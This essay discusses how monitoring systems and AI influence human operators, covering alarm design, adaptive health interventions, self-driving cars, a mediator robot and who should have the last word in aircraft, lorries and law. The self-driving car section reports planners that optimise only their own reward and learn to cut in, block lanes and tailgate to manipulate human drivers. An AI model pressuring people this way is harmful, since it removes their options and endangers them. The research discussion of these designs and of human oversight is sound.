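The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known defence of influencing people's choices in their book *Nudge* (2008). They imagine a school cafeteria where the order of the dishes affects what the children eat. The manager can put the fruit first, put the cake first or choose the order at random, but can't avoid influencing the children. Thaler and Sunstein therefore argue that the manager may as well pick an order that leaves the children better off by their own judgement,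 as long as they can still choose the cake.

Many machines cannot avoid influencing the people who use them. A navigation system has to list one route first, and a dashboard has to put one light nearest the driver's eyes. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes a physical example, in which a robot hands a person an object to put on a shelf. People tend to take the object with whatever grip is most comfortable at first, even if they will have to twist an arm or change grip at the shelf. However the robot holds the object, it makes some grips easier than others. Dragan's group had the robot choose a hold for which the most comfortable grip is also a good one for reaching the shelf.

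The argument works for displays, defaults and handovers, which must take some form. It doesn't work for an alarm, because a monitor can always stay silent, or for a safety score, because the haulage firm could choose not to keep one. Those need a separate argument that they do more good than harm. A cafeteria also has to put its food in some order, but that doesn't justify watching each child come in and rearranging the counter to suit. Critics who regard such tailoring as manipulation object mainly to the watching.

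### Choosing a message

A monitor that influences people works in a cycle. It observes the operator, infers the operator's state, chooses a message and when to send it, observes the response, and updates its estimate. In the lorry it can observe the driver's gaze and steering. At a desk it might have only keystrokes, and the AI that questioned the steroid prescription had only the physician's decision. These signals are ambiguous. Jerky steering can mean the driver is drowsy, in a hurry or fighting a crosswind, so the monitor should keep a probability for each explanation.

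The earlier formula $u = h(x, s)$ gave a single command $u$ for each situation $x$ and signal $s$. Nobody can predict a driver that exactly, so a more realistic model uses $P(u \mid x, s)$, the probability that the driver does $u$ in situation $x$ after signal $s$. If $V(x, u)$ is the value of the result and $k(s)$ the cost of the interruption, the best signal is

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \left[\sum_u P(u \mid x, s)\, V(x, u) - k(s)\right].$$

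Suppose the lorry is drifting and will crash, at a loss of 1000, unless the driver corrects. The monitor can stay silent, play a soft tone or sound a loud alarm. With some invented but plausible figures, the expected costs are:

| Signal | Cost of interruption | Chance that an alert driver corrects | Expected cost if alert | Chance that a drowsy driver corrects | Expected cost if drowsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
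| Silence | 0 | 90% | 100 | 40% | 600 |
| Soft tone | 5 | 97% | 35 | 50% | 505 |
| Loud alarm | 40 | 99% | 50 | 90% | 140 |

The soft tone is best for an alert driver and the loud alarm for a drowsy one. The monitor can only estimate the probability that the driver is drowsy, and on these figures it should sound the loud alarm once that probability passes about 4 per cent. Of the loud alarms sounded at that threshold, about 24 in 25 go to an alert driver.

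The driver's response is also evidence. Suppose an alert driver moves the wheel within a second of the soft tone nine times in ten, and a drowsy driver three times in ten. The monitor starts with a 3 per cent probability of drowsiness, so it plays the soft tone. If the driver doesn't move the wheel, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.7}{0.03 \times 0.7 + 0.97 \times 0.1} \approx 18\%,$$

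which is high enough for the loud alarm. If the driver does respond, the probability falls to about 1 per cent.

Adapting to what people do can matter more than predicting it well at the start. Dragan reports an online experiment in which 234 people worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of points by a short route. One version of the robot worked out the best joint plan at the outset and stuck to it, while another made a new plan after each point the person reached. Teams finished significantly faster with the robot that replanned, and people preferred it, especially early on.

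Timing also affects how people receive a message. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) reviews experiments with robots that step into human conversations. In one experiment, a robot brought a silent third person into a conversation between two others. People who watched recordings thought this was more appropriate after two rounds of back-and-forth than after one, perhaps because by then it was clear that the pair had left someone out.

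### What false alerts use up

Operators who hear many false alerts stop responding to them, which psychologists call habituation. Suppose each false alert cuts a driver's responsiveness by 5 per cent of its current level. After $n$ false alerts, the fraction remaining is $0.95^n$, which is 60 per cent after ten, 36 per cent after twenty and 10 per cent after 45. At one false alert a shift, a driver who used to respond to 90 per cent of alerts would respond to 32 per cent after twenty shifts, or about a month of work.

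The 5 per cent is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic, and it ignores that a warning that turns out to be right probably restores some of the driver's attention. But even a rough figure changes which message is best. Suppose one real emergency is expected in the coming year, and an alarm then would be worth 900 units if the driver were fully responsive. A false alert today reduces that value by 5 per cent, or 45 units, which is nine times the annoyance caused by the soft tone, so a monitor that accounts only for annoyance will sound far too often.

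A low threshold therefore looks much better over a single night than over a year. Designers can raise the threshold, or use a faint signal for weak evidence and keep the loud alarm for strong evidence. Either way, they give up some of the advantage of warnings over takeovers, which is that warnings can come early and often.

### Four channels

Messages can influence an operator through attention, beliefs, the setting of the choice, or incentives. A common model of human choice, used by Dragan's group, helps to distinguish these routes. In this model, people mostly do what serves them best but make mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(R)$, where $R$ is the action's reward to the person. An action worth one unit more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth three units more is about 20 times as likely.

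**Attention.** In the model, people consider all their options, but a driver looking at a phone does not. An alarm or a vibrating seat makes the driver look at the road, and the driver then decides what to do. The signal can be slight. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe a robotic microphone that turned and leaned towards whoever had spoken least, after which group members took turns at active listening more evenly. A short signal that the operator can ignore is a nudge, but an alarm that gets louder until the driver obeys is closer to pressure because ignoring it becomes painful.

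**Belief.** Feedback and explanations change what people expect their actions to lead to. The AI that mentioned the patient's diabetes worked this way. An accurate explanation is closer to teaching than to nudging, since it gives the operator a reason they can examine. But wording can change beliefs without adding facts. In another experiment that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz review, a robot summed up a patient's progress in treatment. People judged the patient more competent, honest and self-disciplined when the robot spoke of the patient's choices and difficulties instead of compliance with the plan.

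Dennis and Fisher suggest a limit for monitors that inform people. A home-help robot might check that a smoker knows the dangers of smoking and, if so, let the person smoke without further comment. Under that rule, the robot would correct ignorance but would not try to change an informed decision.

A system can steer an operator by changing the setting of a choice. Defaults, the order of options and short delays all change how much effort an action takes. For example, a navigation system can include a rest stop unless the driver removes it, or require a second tap before it accepts a route that breaks the limit on driving hours. These are standard nudges, but only while they are easy to refuse. A three-second delay gives the driver time to reconsider, whereas an hour's delay comes close to removing the option.

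**Incentives** such as scores, rankings and pay change the reward, so by definition they are not nudges once the stakes are more than trivial. A safety score that only the driver sees is feedback, but if the employer sees it too, the driver has a new reason to obey the monitor, even when the monitor is wrong about the road. A ranking adds competition with colleagues, and a bonus adds money.

One device can use several channels at once. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, a 2024 paper, simulates a robot that reminds care home residents to take their medicine. A resident can acknowledge the reminder or snooze it. The robot also records every exchange, and a care worker elsewhere reviews the records several times a week. The reminder alone is a mild nudge, but a resident who knows about the records also knows that the care worker will see repeated snoozes.

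### Randomising the messages

Health researchers have developed the most systematic method for choosing messages. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) defines a just-in-time adaptive intervention as one that adapts to a person's rapidly changing internal state in real time and in everyday settings, using phones and wearable devices. "Intervention" has its medical sense here. The phone acts on the person, so in the terms used for the lorry this is over-the-loop influence. A designer has to decide when the system may act, what it measures, which messages it can send, and what rule uses the measurements to choose a message.

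To find a good rule, researchers run micro-randomised trials, which randomise each person repeatedly rather than just once as in an ordinary trial. At every decision time, they randomise whether the person gets a message, then measure what happens over a short period afterwards (*Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes*, 2025). One such trial, Mobile Assistance for Regulating Smoking, ran for ten days with people who were trying to quit.

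Suppose such a trial has 50 participants and six decision times a day for ten days, giving 3,000 random assignments. If people do a breathing exercise in 30 per cent of the hours after a message and 24 per cent of the hours without a message, the message raises the rate by six percentage points. Researchers can then compare the effect in stressful and calm hours, or measure habituation by comparing the effect on the first and tenth days.

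The method becomes less precise when messages are rare. If the system sends one with a probability of 0.1, the usual analysis weights each hour with a message by 10 and each hour without one by about 1.1. A few unusual hours can then change the result considerably, particularly in a small trial.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies the method to people learning a job. Students in a psychotherapy class practised in AI-simulated sessions. After each session, the system randomly assigned them, with equal probability, to one of four kinds of review: with or without AI feedback, and reflecting on either the whole session or single utterances. The researchers measure how much students feel they learn, how they reflect, and whether they use the skills in the next session. The last measure is relevant to the hope that influence teaches,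 because it shows what students do after the feedback has ended.

Most of these trials measure immediate effects, though, and a message can work in the next hour and still lead people to mute the app a week later. *Nonparametric Estimation* covers rules for distant outcomes, such as staying off cigarettes. It suggests keeping some randomness in the final rule, because occasionally sending a message when a fixed rule would have sent none may keep people engaged. The habituation arithmetic is against doing this with an alarm in a lorry, since each unneeded alarm makes the next one less effective. Supportive messages and alarms probably lose their effect in different ways. Researchers also can't ethically withhold an alarm at random from a driver who is heading for a bridge pier, so these trials suit low-stakes messages best.

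### A car that plans for other drivers' reactions

A machine can also influence people by moving. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) point out that self-driving cars usually predict where other cars will go and keep out of the way. Such a car may never manage to merge into busy traffic, because it doesn't account for other drivers making room. Their car instead takes human drivers' reactions into account when planning its movements. The human is driving a different vehicle from the one the AI controls, but the AI still observes and influences the human's behaviour, with its own motion serving as the signal $s$.

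The planner needs a model of what drivers want. The researchers get one by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that starts from recorded behaviour and works out which rewards would make that behaviour sensible. Let $u_R$ be a short sequence of actions by the robot car, $u_H$ a sequence by the human, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ their total rewards. The planner assumes that the human sees the robot's plan and responds as well as possible, and it picks the plan with the best result for the robot given that response:

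$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big).$$

The car carries out the first action of the plan, looks at what the human did, and plans again. Having the car lead and the human follow avoids an endless regress in which each predicts the other's predictions. Planning with this kind of model is still slow. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), it took about four times as long as planning with a naive prediction.

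Sadigh and colleagues built a car that merged in front of a human driver to make the driver slow down. It blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. At a junction it backed up slightly, and the human went first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation, and nobody had programmed them as signals. A study with people in a driving simulator suggested that they worked.

Merging in front of another driver is safe only if that driver is watching. A later paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), describes a car that tests this first. It can make a small move, such as inching forward, and use the other driver's response to estimate their driving style or level of attention, much as the lorry's monitor uses the soft tone. The planner gets extra reward for actions that reduce its uncertainty. Probing worked significantly better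 than passive observation.

The researchers, writing in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), describe the resulting behaviour as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. It counts as influence because the human driver still controls their own car. But little of it is nudging, because it takes away the driver's options. A car across two lanes blocks both, and a driver who has just been cut off can only brake or crash. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a similar planner produced tailgating as a way to make a human change lanes, which most people would call bullying if a human did it.

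This follows from the equations, in which the planner maximises $R_R$, the robot's reward, and uses the human's reward only to predict the human. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which uses the same approach to ease congestion, acknowledges that optimising the robot's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) instead assumes that people drive with some regard for each other's goals, and models the human as planning for both cars. A more direct remedy would be to add the human's reward to the robot's objective, so that the robot is penalised for tailgating. In Dragan's handover task, the two rewards were the same, and the same kind of planning produced a considerate robot. A doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), treats a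 robot's influence on people as part of the problem of keeping them physically safe.

### A robot between patient and carer

Ronald Arkin's team designed an ethical governor to veto unlawful attacks, and Shim and Arkin later adapted the idea for health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, and carers may misread a blank face as indifference or hostility. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* proposes a robot that sits in on therapy sessions and speaks up when the conversation goes wrong. The patient and carer aren't operating a machine, but the robot monitors them and steps in as a monitoring system would with an operator.

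A mediator has to choose what to say and do, and a veto is not enough for that, so Shim and Arkin replaced the weapons governor's constraints with six if-then rules. The rules use true-or-false statements that software derives from microphones, cameras and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat. Four rules forbid the patient to yell, use foul language, interrupt or withdraw into silence. Of the other two, one requires the patient to stay until the session ends, and one requires both people to be safe.

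To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes. The rule fires if the patient's voice then stays a set margin above that average for a set time. The robot turns its head to the patient and says something like "Let's calm down now." If several rules fire together, safety comes first, and the robot uses only one spoken cue at a time. If the patient keeps yelling, the robot treats that cue as ineffective and stops using it, which is a crude form of the updating described for the lorry. The project page *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes a second component for milder problems, which looks for moments when the patient is ashamed and the carer shows too little empathy, and responds only with gestures.

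Symptoms of Parkinson's may trigger the rules by mistake. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz note that people with the disease often speak slowly, struggle to find words and have trouble getting into a conversation. A rule that treats long silence as withdrawal could therefore flag a patient who is trying to speak. Although the aim is to stop carers from misjudging patients, five of the six rules check only the patient's behaviour.

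Nine older people who watched four acted videos of the robot at work noticed this imbalance when researchers interviewed them. They approved when it enforced safety. In the other scenes they found it judgmental, commanding and critical of the patient, even though an expert had warned the designers not to blame patients. They would have preferred a subtle signal to the carer, who could then put things right. Interviews with nine people about acted scenes can't settle the matter, but the viewers' preference fits the general case for influence, which is to give the information to the person best placed to use it. Pettinati and Arkin's *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a later version that first identifies what has gone wrong in the relationship and then chooses a response.

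Some carers want a robot to be firm. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz report that in one study, family carers of people with dementia hoped a robot would act as a neutral third party and make the patient take medicine or exercise, because they found it hard to insist themselves. The patient might not see such a robot as neutral.

### Who supervises whom

All these systems and their users adapt to each other, which makes it hard to say who is in charge. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) examine this in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, using Sheridan's theory of supervisory control. Their example is a recommender system, which offers a user a list of items, records what the user picks, and adjusts the next list.

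The exchange between a user and a recommender can be drawn in two ways. In the first, the user is the supervisor, the list of recommendations is the display, and the clicks are the controls. The recommender is the computer, which the user programs a little with each click. In the second, the recommender is the supervisor, the clicks are its display, the list is its controls, and the user's interests take the place of the computer. Both drawings fit the same model of the interaction, in which today's list affects tomorrow's interests. A lorry driver is in the same position when he adjusts the sensitivity of the lane warning and the warning gradually changes his habits. Neither drawing shows who chose the goal, and the two sides rarely have an equal say in it.

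Rakova and Chowdhury then ask how hard it is for a user to change. They call the effort needed before the system recognises a new preference the barrier to exit, and they propose a way to estimate it from film ratings. For a category $i$, such as violent films, the user's revealed preference at time $t$ is

$$c_t^i = \sum_j m_{tj}^i\, r_{tj},$$

where $r_{tj}$ is the rating of film $j$ and $m_{tj}^i$ is how relevant the category is to that film. If a user gives 5 to a film with a relevance of 0.9 and 4 to a film with a relevance of 0.5, then $c$ is 6.5. They set an upper and a lower threshold at two standard deviations above and below the recent average, and average these across categories. The barrier to exit is the sum of $c$ over the period between a crossing of the upper threshold and a crossing of the lower one. A user who moves away from violent films quickly gets a low figure, and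 one who keeps rating them for months gets a high one.

Rakova and Chowdhury try their measure on public data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and show the results for one user across categories such as violence, animation and dystopia. The data contain ratings but not MovieLens's recommendations, so the measure can't distinguish a system that kept offering violent films from a user who lost interest in them slowly. It also rises with the number of films a person rates. Rakova and Chowdhury call it a proxy and say it doesn't generalise easily from one user to another.

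The idea is easier to apply when the scoring rule is known. Suppose the lorry driver's safety score is the average of the last 100 shifts, and a driver who used to score 60 a shift now scores 90. After $n$ better shifts the average is $60 + 0.3n$, so it takes 67 shifts, more than three months of work, to reach 80. Until then, an employer who looks only at the average is still judging the old driving. A 20-shift average would reach 80 in 14 shifts, but a single bad night would count five times as much.

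## The case for leaving the last word to the operator

People who want operators to have the last word would let an AI brake, steer, warn or keep score, as long as the operator can cancel its interventions and disregard its messages. They argue that whoever is held responsible for an outcome must be able to decide it, and that operators meet situations no designer foresaw. They object less to the monitoring itself than to operators having no quick way to contest it, as when a driver's safety score takes 67 shifts to recover.

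Charles Billings, who studied aviation safety at NASA, built a philosophy of cockpit design on both arguments. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) starts from American aviation law, which gives the pilot in command almost unlimited authority because that pilot bears the final responsibility for the flight. He concludes that the human operator must be in command. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings applying the same argument to air traffic control. Billings argued that we will hold the controller responsible in the end, and that nobody can be responsible for something they lack full authority over.

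If the law moved responsibility for a crash from the lorry driver to the manufacturer, fairness to the driver would no longer require giving the driver the last word. Supporters would then have to rely on the argument about unforeseen situations.

Billings's examples include a United Airlines DC-10 that lost an engine in 1989. Debris cut the hydraulic lines, which disabled the normal flight controls. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing. A safety filter that assumed working controls would have had no useful command to send. But Billings also notes that human error contributes to about two thirds of airline accidents. And he was comparing pilots with the computers of 1991, which could handle new situations only in narrow fields. Today's AI is much more flexible,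 so that comparison needs new evidence.

Billings argued that an operator needs more than a cancel button to be in command. The operator has to stay involved and informed, and the automation has to be predictable enough for the operator to notice when it fails. He also wanted automated systems to monitor the pilot, since people fail unpredictably too, and he wanted each side to know what the other intends. Lane-keeping systems usually have a simple version of this last feature, in that they don't intervene when the driver indicates.

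A related idea, meaningful human control, comes largely from debates about autonomous weapons. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) explains that it concerns how much influence a person should have over an action, and how much understanding and moral awareness they need. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own moral role in using it. An AI that steers the lorry back towards a stranded car fails the first condition, because it cannot respond to the driver's reason for moving over. An automatic pull-up that saves an unconscious pilot may meet both, if its designers understood what they were building. Meaningful human control is therefore a weaker requirement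 than Billings's, since the human in control need not be the operator.

### Limits that hold and limits that yield

The Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777 treat a pilot's extreme commands differently. Both are fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers sit between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the plane. In normal operation, the A320 follows the pilot's commands only up to fixed limits. However far the pilot moves the stick, the aircraft will not exceed 2.5 g (lift of two and a half times its weight), bank beyond 67 degrees, or raise its nose far enough to stall the wing.

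Pilots can override the flight limits on Boeing's 777. As the pilot approaches a threshold, lights and sounds give a warning and the controls get heavier (Aviation Today, 1999). A pilot who banks past 35 degrees feels the wheel push back, but can push harder and keep rolling. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can still pull past 2.5 g, and even to 5 g.

In the notation used for the lorry, the Airbus limit on lift is an intervention. If $u$ is the load the pilot asks for, the aircraft delivers $v = \min(u, 2.5)$. The Boeing limit is influence, because the extra force is a signal $s$ that may change what the pilot asks for, but the aircraft always delivers $v = u$. Billings suggests calling a limit the pilot cannot exceed "envelope limitation" instead of the usual "envelope protection".

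Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for the American pilots' union, preferred limits that pilots can override. Aviation Today quotes his quip that loads above 3.8 g may damage the aircraft's structure, but hitting the ground damages it more. His figure is close to the 3.75 g that regulators require an airliner to withstand without breaking, which is one and a half times the 2.5 g it must withstand without permanent damage.

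A rough calculation shows how much the extra load could help. An aircraft pulling out of a dive at speed $V$ and load $n$ follows a curve of radius

$$r = \frac{V^2}{g(n-1)},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. In levelling out from a dive at angle $\theta$, it loses a height of $r(1-\cos\theta)$. At 150 metres per second and 20 degrees, that is about 92 metres at 2.5 g and 49 metres at 3.8 g. A pilot with 60 metres to spare would survive only by exceeding the Airbus limit.

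The wing cannot always produce enough lift to reach the 2.5 g limit. The most lift it can produce before stalling grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft at 1.3 times its stalling speed can reach only $1.3^2$, or 1.69 g. The limit therefore makes no difference below about 1.6 times the stalling speed. During a slow approach to a runway, when the aircraft may well be close to the ground, pulling too hard stalls it. The Airbus design has an advantage here, because a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce. In a Boeing, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull without stalling.

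Which design is better depends on how often a pilot who exceeds the limit is making a mistake. Let $e$ be the share of such commands that are mistakes, $D$ the average loss when a mistake goes through, and $T$ the loss when a limit blocks a command that was necessary. Suppose the heavier controls stop a fraction $\varphi$ of the mistakes and deter a fraction $\psi$ of the necessary commands. The fixed limit then does better when

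$$e(1-\varphi)D > (1-e)(1-\psi)T.$$

With the invented figures $D = 10$, $T = 1000$, $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\psi = 0.1$, the fixed limit is better only if $e$ exceeds $900/902$, meaning that fewer than one command in about 450 is necessary. Airbus's design makes sense if pilots who exceed the limits are almost always wrong, and Boeing's if designers sometimes miss a case that pilots can recognise.

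Airbus's limits also depend on good sensor readings. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Brazil to France. The autopilot disconnected and the stall limit stopped working. A pilot raised the nose until the wing stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. Billings had asked in 1991 whether pilots who believe that a system protects them from errors will pay less attention to safe limits. One crash is not enough evidence to answer that question, but on Flight 447 the pilots got the last word back when they were confused and had little time.

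### Time to cancel

Operators have the last word over an on-the-loop intervention only if they can cancel it in time to make a difference. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, says people must be able to start, end and sometimes revise their own interventions against the AI easily, quickly and reliably. The effect should be temporary, and the display should make clear when the AI has resumed, so that nobody forgets to switch the AI back on. People also need to know why the AI is acting as it is, because a dirty camera calls for a different response from a situation the software was never built to handle.

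Some cancel controls are hard to use in practice. Billings describes a device that Piper fitted to its Arrow light aircraft to stop pilots from landing with the wheels up. It lowered the wheels automatically when speed and power were low. A pilot who was flying slowly on purpose, high above the ground, could prevent this only by holding down a bypass switch, which was difficult when flying the aircraft took both hands.

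Using force on the controls can also be a poor way to cancel an automatic action. In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), by a team at the FAA, the American aviation regulator, lists conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot among the contributing causes. The pilot tried to overcome the autopilot by force, according to the aviation journalist Learmount. He was pushing the nose down to land while the autopilot adjusted the tail to climb. This older Airbus did not have the A320's fixed limits, and the pilot could have disconnected the autopilot, but a right to cancel does little to help an operator who thinks pushing harder is enough.

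Even with a perfect override button, a driver may cancel automatic emergency braking too late. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 2.5 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to realise that the braking is needless and cancel it, the car has already slowed to 8 m/s, and the car behind may have hit it.

The monitor could announce an intervention a second and a half earlier, but it would then make more false interventions because it could no longer wait until the last moment. Another option is to let drivers cancel interventions in advance, for example by suspending lane correction for the next five minutes of roadworks. That helps only with false interventions the driver can predict.

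The Carnegie Council makes a similar point about weapons and warning systems. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer, had 30 minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack alarm was real, and he correctly judged it false. Many automated systems now act within milliseconds, which leaves no time for that kind of judgement.

### What a refusal costs

Petrov's alarm was over-the-loop influence, because he still decided whether to pass it on. For operators to have the last word under this form of influence, they must be able to ignore a message, or switch the messages off, without suffering for it.

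Herrmann treats ignoring a warning as a legitimate way to intervene. In his example, an AI warns a plant operator that a pump is about to fail. She has a spare pump ready, so she leaves the old one running to see how reliable the prediction is. She might then raise the alarm threshold and check whether the new setting would still have caught past failures. An employer who counts every ignored warning as misconduct would end such experiments.

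The effect of a penalty is easy to calculate. Suppose obeying a needless warning costs the operator $C$, ignoring a correct one costs $L$, and every recorded refusal costs an extra $m$ in lost pay or standing. If $p$ is the probability that the warning is correct, the operator does better to obey when

$$pL + m > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C-m}{C+L}.$$

Once $m$ exceeds $C$, the operator should obey even when they are certain the warning is wrong. The operator still has the formal right to refuse, but in effect the AI makes the decision.

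Blame can penalise operators even when no points or pay are at stake. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare and housing. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Following the software is probably safer for the worker, because they can at least point to its recommendation.

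The right to the last word also weakens when operators have to use it too often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls it "approval fatigue" when people get so many requests to approve an AI agent's actions that they stop paying attention. A driver who has to accept or reject forty suggestions a shift will probably stop weighing them.

A haulage firm could send records of refused warnings to a safety analyst who is not allowed to pass on drivers' names. Aviation has a similar system in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports of incidents on behalf of the regulator. This is better than deleting all records of refusals, which would remove the penalty for refusing but also the evidence of which warnings were wrong.

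### Who takes the blame

If operators have the last word only in theory, holding them responsible is unfair by Billings's own argument. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

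The Uber crash in Tempe is a common example. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the official investigation. The car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its designers had not programmed it to recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. For about four seconds it switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It first warned the test driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Htin reports that Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment.

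The late warning doesn't clear her entirely. Her job was to watch the road, and someone who was watching might have seen Herzberg well before the alarm. But Uber had asked her to hover her hands and feet over the controls without touching them, through long stretches when nothing happened. Chiodo and colleagues argue that many so-called human errors come from arrangements like this, and that courts should be cautious about scapegoating the human for them.

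In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe the "MABA-MABA trap", in which lawmakers see an algorithm do something badly and add a human who is supposed to be good at it, without checking whether the two work well together. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They would instead regulate the whole human-machine system, as the law already does to some extent for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. People who add an AI monitor to make up for drowsy drivers fall into the same trap in reverse if they assume that the combination will have the strengths of both.

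The fair answer to who is responsible depends on what the monitor did:

| What the monitor did | Who should answer by default | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| It overrode the operator | The manufacturer, or the firm that chose the settings | The operator created the danger, or had a real chance to cancel and saw the need |
| It warned, and the operator decided | The operator | The warning came too late or was wrong, or the employer punished refusals |
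| It stayed silent when it should have acted | The operator shares the blame with the manufacturer or the firm | The operator had good reason to rely on it, or had switched it off |

Billings describes the crashes of a Northwest jet at Detroit and a Delta jet at Dallas. Both crews had apparently skipped a required check of the aircraft's settings before take-off, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not sound. The crews had a duty to check, but Billings suggests that after years of reliable warnings, pilots can come to depend on a system meant as a backup, which gives its maker a larger share of the responsibility than the word "backup" implies.

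When a driver and an AI both continuously apply torque to a steering wheel, their contributions can be almost impossible to separate. Chiodo and colleagues argue that systems like this face an unavoidable trade-off. A person who can only accept or stop a computer's output has a clear role but little influence. A person who exchanges many inputs with the computer has much more influence, but nobody may be able to tell afterwards whose input caused a failure.

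Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British asbestos law. When a worker exposed to asbestos by several employers developed cancer, no one could prove which employer's asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held in 2006 that each employer should pay according to its share of the exposure, so an employer responsible for 30 per cent of the exposure paid 30 per cent of the damages. A court could similarly divide the damages from a lorry crash by how much the driver, the haulage firm and the manufacturer had each raised the risk. But Parliament reversed the asbestos rule for that cancer within months, because victims could lose part of their compensation when an employer had gone out of business.

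Htin would require firms that use an AI to design the human operator's job around what people can actually do, and to train operators for the system's failures. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume that the developer had been negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and the firms using their systems would both have to keep monitoring the system and report serious failures. These duties would help operators most when a last-second warning is the company's main defence.

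### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law gives this position some support. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

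Amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 gave providers of high-risk systems more time to comply, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that evaluate workers, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

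Chiodo and colleagues read the word "effectively" as requiring more than a person with a stop button, but they point out that the law does not specify what would be enough. Crootof and colleagues had already cited the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate such systems.

A larger gap here is that Article 14 protects people's control over an AI but barely covers an AI placed over a person. The safety score comes from software that monitors and evaluates workers, which counts as high-risk, so somebody must be able to overrule it. But that could be a manager at head office, and the driver being scored might have no say. The article does not cover the lorry's automatic steering at all, because the Act leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own safety legislation, which lawmakers must update with the Act's requirements in mind.

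### When the operator is the danger

An operator who can always cancel an intervention can defeat the monitor even when the operator is the danger. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The Airbus A320's fixed limits did not prevent the crash, because a steady descent into a mountain stays within them. A system that pulled up automatically would have helped only if the co-pilot could not turn it off, and even the F-16's Auto GCAS lets pilots override it.

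Operators with good intentions can defeat a safety system too. In 1979, a stuck valve was draining cooling water from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. As Elish recounts, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted. A journalist who covered the accident later said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

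Billings's supporters have a good reply to the example of Three Mile Island. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings the operators did have were misleading. The operators were in command but lacked the information that Billings thinks people in command must have. Better instruments might have prevented the mistake without taking away anyone's authority.

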